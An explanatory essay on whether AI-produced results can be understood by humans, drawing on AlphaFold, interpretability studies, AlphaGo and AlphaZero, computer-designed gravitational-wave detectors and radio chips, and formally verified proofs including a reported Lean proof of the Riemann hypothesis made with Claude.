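By this standard, the programs were not clearly wrong about glycine. The other two changes should have driven ATP out.

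Masters and colleagues repeated the three tests with AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with bound molecules. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly, it placed the molecule in the same position after the damage. Memory of particular structures cannot be the whole reason, because three of the four programs also kept a drug-like molecule in the altered pocket of MEK1, in a structure that was not in their training data. The team suggests that the alignment partly explains this. A protein with a few changed residues is still so similar to the original that the database search is likely to return the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same.

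The programs do respond to some chemistry. When the team replaced ATP's negatively charged part with more and more positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of such programs depends strongly on how closely a new case resembles their training data.

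These failures suggest that AlphaFold does not understand why proteins have their shapes, so it is a poor precedent for a superintelligence that understands things it cannot explain to us. It does badly on Woodward's test because its predictions are unreliable when conditions change. AlphaFold 3 is far better than a chemistry student at predicting the structure of a natural protein, but worse at predicting whether ATP would still fit. The student could work out that it would not from knowing that phenylalanine is bulky and ATP is charged.

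### Looking for readable features inside the network

Tests on a network's outputs cannot show how it reached them, so Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, intervened in the calculations of three programs: Boltz-1, OpenFold (a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences.

The team studied two simple structures: the helix, which is a coil, and the hairpin, a stretch of chain that doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. They ran a protein with a hairpin through the network, copied the numbers that represented the hairpin, and pasted them into the calculation for a protein that had helices in the corresponding place. They also tried the reverse swap. When they pasted the numbers at every block, the first protein's structure appeared in the second in about 40 percent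 of roughly 10,000 trials across both kinds of swap.

Lu and colleagues then returned to the successful trials and pasted in numbers at one block at a time. Pasting numbers that represented individual residues had an effect mainly in the first eight of ESMFold's 48 blocks, while pasting those that represented pairs of residues had an effect from about block 25 onward. The other two programs showed the same two stages.

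The team also worked out what some of the numbers represented. They subtracted the average of the numbers for negatively charged residues from the average for positively charged ones, and used the difference to make any residue's apparent charge more positive or negative. Giving two neighbouring helices opposite apparent charges produced hairpins in all three programs. In ESMFold, giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same apparent charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart. In the late blocks, the pair representation encoded approximate distances, and a simple linear formula could use it to recover about 90 percent of the variation in the real distances.

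So these networks use the rule that opposite charges attract. This is consistent with the findings of Masters and colleagues, because a network can use a correct rule at one point in its calculation while other evidence, such as the shapes of related proteins, outweighs it in the final answer. However, Lu and colleagues studied small, common pieces of structure, and most of their full transplants failed.

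To choose what to look for, Lu and colleagues relied on what they already knew about chemistry. A sparse autoencoder can search for features without such a list, and it does not rely on each unit having a single meaning. According to *PairSAE* (2026), which applies the technique to co-folding models, it approximates the network's numbers as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

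Here x is the list of numbers the network holds for a residue, each d is a dictionary entry, and each h is the amount of that entry present. Training pushes most h values to zero. If this works well, each entry stands for one recognisable property, such as "buried in the core", and researchers name the entry by looking at the residues where its h is largest.

In InterPLM, Simon and Zou applied this technique to ESM-2, the language model inside ESMFold, and used another language model to name the features automatically. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) extended the technique to the large version of ESM-2 that ESMFold uses. Adjusting features made ESMFold predict structures that were more exposed to the surrounding water from the same sequence.

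ESMFold uses ESM-2 to process the sequence, then folds the protein in a later part called the trunk. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on five of the trunk's 48 blocks. The autoencoders re-expressed the trunk's 1,024 numbers for each residue using at most 16 of 8,192 features at a time, and captured 86 to 90 percent of the variation. A language model labelled 8,567 features, including some from the trunk's representation of residue pairs. About 91 percent of the pair features were about geometry, such as contacts between distant residues.

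Liu and colleagues checked that the trunk adds information to what ESM-2 provides. A simple classifier using ESM-2's numbers scored 0.636 at distinguishing touching pairs of residues from other pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding the trunk's features raised the score to 0.954.

The team then traced how features in one block influence features in later ones. About 73 percent of the links fitted known biochemistry. For example, a feature for leucine, which tends to sit in a protein's core, contributed to a feature for contacts between distant parts of the chain. Other links made no chemical sense, such as one from features for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form.

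The remaining 27 percent are hard to interpret. A strange link may mean that the label is wrong, the network uses a statistical shortcut, or the network has learned chemistry biologists don't know about. Comparing links with known biochemistry cannot distinguish these possibilities, and would count a real discovery as a failure. The links are also fairly weak evidence of causation. When Liu and colleagues switched off an upstream feature, the linked feature changed 1.42 times as much as it did after a comparable control.

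The dictionaries also miss 10 to 14 percent of the variation in the numbers for single residues, and a list of features with partial links between them is far from a full account of how the network got from one sequence to one structure. Most of this detailed work concerns ESMFold rather than AlphaFold. Even so, researchers have learned to interpret parts of the calculation within a few years, and so far they have found mostly chemistry and geometry that biologists recognise.

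### Understanding a protein without understanding the network

Biologists may not need a full account of the network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. She contrasts a network that classifies skin lesions with one that supposedly infers sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Both are opaque, but doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to disease, so the first network can contribute to their understanding. The second lacks comparable evidence connecting faces to sexual orientation.

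Blind tests against experiments firmly link AlphaFold's predictions to the final shapes of most ordinary proteins. The link is weak for proteins with two folds and for altered binding sites. Researchers have also looked for a link to the folding path and found almost none. Sullivan's argument therefore implies that AlphaFold can help biologists understand what follows from a protein's shape, but not how the protein folds.

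If AlphaFold correctly predicts that residues 12 and 47 touch in a hypothetical protein, a biologist can explain why the charges on those residues vary together across related proteins, and can test the explanation by reversing one charge or both. The biologist can do this without knowing how AlphaFold made the prediction.

One objection is that a strong link shows only that a prediction is correct. The oracle that Krenn and Champion imagine would have the strongest possible link and might still explain nothing. A possible answer, suggested by the example, is that the explanation comes from combining the predicted shape with a theory people already understand, in this case the attraction between charges. Sullivan's argument works for AlphaFold because biologists have such a theory. It would be less reassuring if a machine made reliable predictions in a field with no theory to combine them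 with.

### Whether AlphaFold's discoveries are beyond comprehension

There is a good deal of truth in the claim that AlphaFold already makes discoveries humans cannot comprehend. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, many of them accurately, by a calculation that no person can follow from start to finish. For most of those proteins, nobody can derive from physics why the chain takes that shape rather than another. Many of the structures are therefore unexplained themselves, in addition to coming from an opaque method, at least where experiments or strong evidence from similar proteins confirm them.

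AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without explaining why the chain folds that way, but this doesn't show that humans cannot understand the reason. The explanation was missing before AlphaFold existed, and determining a structure with X-rays doesn't provide it either, although that method is transparent. Biologists already have Anfinsen's general explanation of folding and lack only the detailed calculation for each protein. Nothing suggests that this calculation requires concepts that people could not form.

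There is little reason to think that AlphaFold contains the missing explanation of why proteins have their shapes in a form too advanced for humans. Its failures on fold-switching proteins and altered pockets suggest that it relies on a mixture of real chemical regularities, evolutionary evidence and memorized shapes. AlphaFold is a clear precedent for reaching correct results by an opaque method, but not for reaching results beyond human reach. It is a weaker precedent for unexplained results, because it greatly increased the number of known shapes but did not create the puzzle of why proteins have them.

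## Game strategies and engineering designs that worked before anyone could explain them

The structures that AlphaFold predicts look like other protein structures, so biologists know how to read them. In some other fields, programs have produced results, such as a move in a board game or an arrangement of mirrors and lasers, that baffled experts even when they could see the finished product. These cases are closer to what people imagine a superintelligence's incomprehensible discoveries would be like. In several of them, experts later worked out why the result was good.

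### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround more territory than their opponent. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for any program to examine. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, narrowed its search with two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind, the policy network chose moves to consider and the value network predicted who would win. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then from games against versions of itself.

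In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. A Google Arts & Culture page quotes Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, as saying that the move goes against all conventional teaching. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move.

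That number measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it is to understand. Players may avoid a move they could easily understand because their teachers told them to. According to DeepMind, the move worked because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This explanation could have been made up afterward to fit the result, but Go players can test it by returning to the position before move 37, trying the more usual moves, and using a strong program to compare the results.

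Some of the AlphaGo moves that impressed Ke Jie, then the world's top player, may have been mistakes that no human was strong enough to punish. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that he lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that no human had even touched the edge of the truth of Go. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, beat that version 89–11.

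### Chess engines

Chess players have had longer to get used to stronger programs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its play in the second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating. Carter argues in *The Legibility Problem* that today's best engines often play in ways too advanced for human players to fully understand. Players trust the engines anyway, because the engines are clearly better.

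A chess engine can show the sequences of moves it examined, but a player wants a reason that also applies to other positions, such as that the move weakens the pawns around the enemy king. If every alternative fails for a different reason many moves later, there may be no general reason, and the player can check the move without learning much from it. Carter doesn't estimate how often this happens, and a move that puzzles grandmasters may still have a reason they could learn.

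### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network nevertheless contained many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

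The team represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, the same length as the list z that one layer of the network holds for a chess position. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The team took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected, and searched for a v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

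v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to keep off the board, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move, because these were more likely to involve ideas that it had learned late.

They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether v was easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This eliminated 27.1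 percent of the rest.

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles took part in the human test. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
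| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

These results are encouraging, but four players are too few to show how well the method works in general. No comparison group took the second test without studying AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved partly because the lesson encouraged them to look for strange moves. The players may also have learned more than their scores show. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that in the second test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another.

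The filters also favoured concepts that are easy to teach by example. Many of the discarded candidates were probably already familiar or applied to only one position, but others may have been too hard to teach. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but leaves open whether they could learn all of them.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters could learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king vulnerable. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. Anyone who follows this can say why AlphaZero's move is good and what would change if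 the pawn were elsewhere, as Woodward's test requires.

It is less clear whether anyone understands the general concept behind the puzzle. The grandmaster who studied it improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, but they warn that this description may be incomplete and concede that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common.

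One grandmaster seems not to have learned another concept, which involved accepting a loss of material in exchange for space. In the final test, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because it seemed to let Black keep a material advantage. Schut and colleagues suspect that people miss such moves because they learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that AlphaZero never had to follow. If so, some of the difficulty comes from human habits, which training can change.

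### Professional Go after 2016

The evidence from Go covers many more players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for each move, and compared how likely the human's choice and the program's choice were to lead to a win.

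Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break with tradition.

*Computers and chess masters* summarises two studies that make the causal claim more convincing. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. The other study found that Korean players who had no access to such a program during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

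However, a professional who memorises a program's opening will make better moves without necessarily knowing why they are better, and the first human to copy a new move from a program would count as having played something novel. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, which either copying or understanding could explain. The experiment with AlphaZero is more informative because the grandmasters had to solve unfamiliar positions without help.

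Go players have learned from the programs but still play far below their level. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a player rated 1,285 points lower would win about one game in 1,600.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Unlike a game strategy, a scientific instrument has to work in the physical world. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space and time from events such as colliding black holes. Laser beams travel back and forth along two four-kilometre arms, and a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched by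 computer for better detector layouts. *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025 (Nanowerk, 2025).

Ten mirrors and beamsplitters (devices that divide a beam in two) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. To avoid trying these layouts one at a time, the team defined a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter or similar device surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so one grid can represent many layouts. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including laser powers, distances and the transparency of each mirror.

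The search program, Urania, started from thousands of grids, most of them random. It repeatedly adjusted them by small amounts in whatever direction improved the simulated sensitivity, added some random variation, and concentrated on the more promising designs. At the same time, it removed parts that had no effect. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

A transparent method can produce a puzzling result. Urania contains no trained neural network, and the rule by which it accepts a change is easy to state, so its method is much more transparent than AlphaFold's. Yet its designs were harder to understand than AlphaFold's structures. Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the early outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" and lacked symmetry or beauty.

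The team compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO detectors. They first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for the same task, so that a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. At least 50 designs did. The best one for studying what happens after neutron stars merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could detect mergers 4.1 times as far away, so it should observe about 69 times as many, because the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of the distance.

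These results are simulated, and nobody has built the detectors. The main comparison left out thermal noise, the disturbance from heat in the mirrors, which turned out to be unacceptably high in the simplified designs with very short light paths. The team had to redesign them with longer paths, and the general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full benefit. When the team simulated too few frequencies, the search produced designs that were sensitive at those frequencies but not between them. Explaining a baffling design is one way to tell whether it is brilliant or only exploits a weakness in the test.

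### How physicists explained three of the detectors

Krenn and colleagues began by removing as much as they could. They set each optical part to its most or least transparent state and kept the change if sensitivity barely fell. They also removed unnecessary gaps, replaced clusters of mirrors with a single mirror where the cluster did the same job, and optimised what was left. They then looked for familiar components and worked out what each did.

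LIGO splits one laser beam between its two arms, but most of the designs they examined use an unusual arrangement in which a separate laser shines into the far end of each arm. The lasers are exactly out of step and a mirror blocks one of the two exits, so at the other exit the unwanted laser light cancels while the signals from the two arms add together. The design for detecting supernovae (exploding stars) also sends the signal through a cavity with mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, so little that the beam can push them.

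To find out whether this push mattered, the team made the mirrors in the simulation infinitely heavy, which kept them from moving. Letting the mirrors move made the signal about a thousand times stronger and increased the noise only slightly. The physicists also had a theory that accounted for the difference, so their explanation passes Woodward's test.

Quanta Magazine reports that the team took months to understand why a design had an extra three-kilometre ring for the light to circulate in. They concluded that it probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive all along if its builders had thought of this.

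Urania's detector for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive of the three, and the team accepted half the sensitivity to make it simpler. They therefore explained a weaker version of the design, and did not fully account for what the extra complexity had added.

In a smaller experiment, physicists went from a puzzling computer design to an explanation and then a working apparatus. In the early 1990s, the physicist Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, so that they would share a single quantum state. Mario Krenn's group later used a program called PyTheus to look for the best way to do this. Its design was so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. It turned out to use an idea from a separate field, multiphoton interference, and to be simpler than the original. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that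 the design should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it did.

### Radio chips

Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, radar and satellites, contain metal structures that guide electromagnetic waves. Engineers usually build these structures from a limited set of standard templates. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues instead used inverse design, in which an engineer specifies how the structure should behave and a program searches for a shape that behaves that way. They sped up the search by using deep learning to replace slow simulations with quick predictions. They created several complex structures and complete broadband circuits this way, with designs taking minutes.

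The Princeton team, led by Kaushik Sengupta, now also searches for the circuit's overall architecture, according to AInauten's *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine*. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes a similar method for 3D-printed microwave components, which perform well despite small variations in manufacturing.

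Physicists know the equations that govern all of these shapes, so an engineer can simulate any proposed change and see its effect. But as with individual protein structures, there is no short explanation of why this particular shape works.

### Why some designs were easier to explain

The detectors consist of distinct parts, which made them easier to explain than the chips. Physicists can remove a mirror or fix it in place and see what it contributes. In a chip's irregular piece of metal, many areas affect the wave at once, and an individual area may have no separate function. The physicists also had existing theories about the parts, just as the grandmasters could describe AlphaZero's plans in terms of pawns, weak squares and exposed kings.

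A simple result is not enough without a theory that explains it. Quanta Magazine describes a machine-learning model that found a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the universe's mass. The formula is easy to read and fits the data better than one that people had devised, but nobody can yet explain why it holds. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist who worked on it, said it lacks "the story about how you get there".

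Whether a design gets explained also depends on people's time and interest. Krenn and colleagues published full explanations of only three of their detectors and put the whole set in a public collection for others to study. The remaining detectors may be no harder to understand. A chip manufacturer can measure whether a design works and may see no reason to pay for an explanation, especially if a design that people can follow would perform worse.

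## Computer-checked proofs that no one yet understands

An engineer who cannot explain a design can still build it and measure how well it performs. A theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so mathematicians cannot test most theorems this way and need a proof instead. Proofs have traditionally also shown readers why a theorem is true, but computers can now establish that a theorem is true without showing why.

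Even a short proof may be better at showing that a rule is true than at explaining why. The first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4². The rule holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. A drawing explains the rule better, by showing that an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots turns an n-by-n square of dots into the next larger square. Anyone who has seen the drawing can imagine a cube of small blocks growing in the same way, and work out that the numbers to add are 1, 7, 19 and so on.

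### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which people write formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). To write a formal proof, a person first states the theorem precisely, then spells out every step of the proof. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic and a few basic axioms.

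Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a gap, but it accepts valid proofs that are needlessly long or obscure. It also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. If someone defined "prime" in a way that accidentally included 9, Lean would still accept valid proofs about the wrong numbers. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but they can leave checking the proof to the machine.

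The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem added certainty but no new explanation. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, and specialists have studied it ever since, so people already had an explanation of why the theorem is true. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, later produced a formal version in eleven days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who had led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

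### Computer proofs before AI

Mathematicians first faced this separation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be replaced by something simpler, which would give an even smaller map needing five colours. That is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

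Anyone can follow this strategy, but no one could check all the cases by hand, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal version in another proof checker, Coq. It removed most of the doubt about errors but did not provide a shorter explanation. Four decades after the original proof, mathematicians still relied on computers to check the cases.

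The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is an even purer example. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers a, b and c for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue without making any triple all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour that many numbers. The researchers used symmetry and search rules to reduce them to about a trillion cases, and the resulting proof took up 200 terabytes. Their method is clear, but the proof doesn't show why the limit is 7,825.

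Other mathematicians used proof checkers on proofs written by people. Thomas Hales turned to one because he wanted to convince the world that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, had "small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with the proof checker Lean and made only minor corrections, according to the project's own presentation (Lean, 2026). With Lean as a guide, the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

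In all these cases, somebody knew the overall strategy before the computer began. The person who released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not fully understand parts of its strategy.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann zeta function begins as an infinite sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s may be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function in a unique way to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that all of these others have real part 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line, the critical line. According to *The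 Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database lists more than 103 billion of them, all on the line. But this leaves infinitely many unchecked.

The zeros matter because they control how far the prime numbers stray from their expected pattern. There are 78,498 primes below one million, while a formula due to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes. The error is 129. A zero with real part σ makes the error for primes up to x swing by roughly x to the power σ, so zeros further to the right would allow larger errors. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for any x above about 2,700 must be less than

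√x · ln x / (8π)

which is about 550 for x = 1,000,000.

Mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone could prove it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) says that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

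### The release of 20 November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that, working with Claude, he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in patterns, such as those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. He had worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the note at length.

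Alpöge released a Lean library instead of a paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than all humans combined had ever written.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof of the classical hypothesis. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they reported four checks:

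1. *The statement is correct.* Alpöge's library uses the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. *The library compiles.* Dozens of people ran the code without errors, and all obtained the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* The community wrote a file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
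4. *The proof is valid.* Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The fourth check addresses the concern that the proof might exploit a bug in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The community ran the checkers on an inert copy of the files so that any malicious code in the originals could not interfere.

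Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks on the proof. One program took about 28 minutes to accept it and another took just over three. In a third, five files hit a limit on the number of steps but passed when he raised it. He also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume its own conclusion.

These checks are very strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true. An error could survive only if several independent programs had all missed the same mistake, or if experts had misread a short, much-studied definition. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent even before the checks were complete, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. But none of the checks required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true.

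### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on a simpler counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the task is to limit how many solutions an equation can have. His method is to build another polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so many times over, in the way that (x − 3)¹⁰ is zero ten times over at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes m times over at each of N solutions, then

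mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes ten times over at each solution therefore allows at most 100 solutions. Without these repeats, which mathematicians call multiplicity, the limit would be 1,000.

Mathematicians show that a polynomial vanishes many times over at a point by differentiating it, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge had found a simpler setting where two ideas could be combined to get around this problem, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the Riemann hypothesis. Their substitute for multiplicity was a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one automorphic form, a function with many symmetries, into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is one million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their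 chairs".

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the mathematician acknowledged a limited command of higher-rank automorphic forms, some of the most technical mathematics in the proof. In a footnote, he said that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that his description of them, which drew on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He added that the Lean code should settle any doubt, and that he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

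Many news reports repeated Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the length of a machine-generated written version. On 23 November he said that the figure was a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026). The 17 million lines of code are real, but he acknowledged that they contained a lot of superfluous material, and neither figure measures how hard the mathematics is.

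### From 17 million lines to six pages

Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively and "likely immediately". Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and would fill around 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that this version keeps the original's five main theorems and passed independent checks. Sernau's team wrote the other version to be easier to read. It is about four times as long, at around 300,000 lines, because an explanation often has to spell out details that a checker doesn't need.

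Lean made this work much safer. Someone who shortens an ordinary proof may unknowingly remove a necessary step, but Sernau's team could rerun the checkers after every change.

Other mathematicians started to translate the code into ordinary mathematics. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the central argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. One of the main ideas is to build objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. As a simple illustration, a positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 1,048,576, so proving that it is also smaller than a million would give a contradiction. In Rubinstein's account, a similar conflict between divisibility and size leads to the exponent 1/2 in the hypothesis.

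His 265-page draft of 22 November still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Bartosz Naskręcki produced a 1,155-page account, and the rh-lean-roadmap project produced one of 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both, and by the end of November no one had completed an independent human review.

On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note titled *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its main result, the fourth-power criterion. Holtz defines a weighted count of certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers, 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that each sample accounts for the numbers it skips. She proves that if the sampled total stays below a bound of order T²⁺ᵋ, for every positive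 ε, the Riemann hypothesis must be true. A single zero away from the critical line would make the total exceed that bound.

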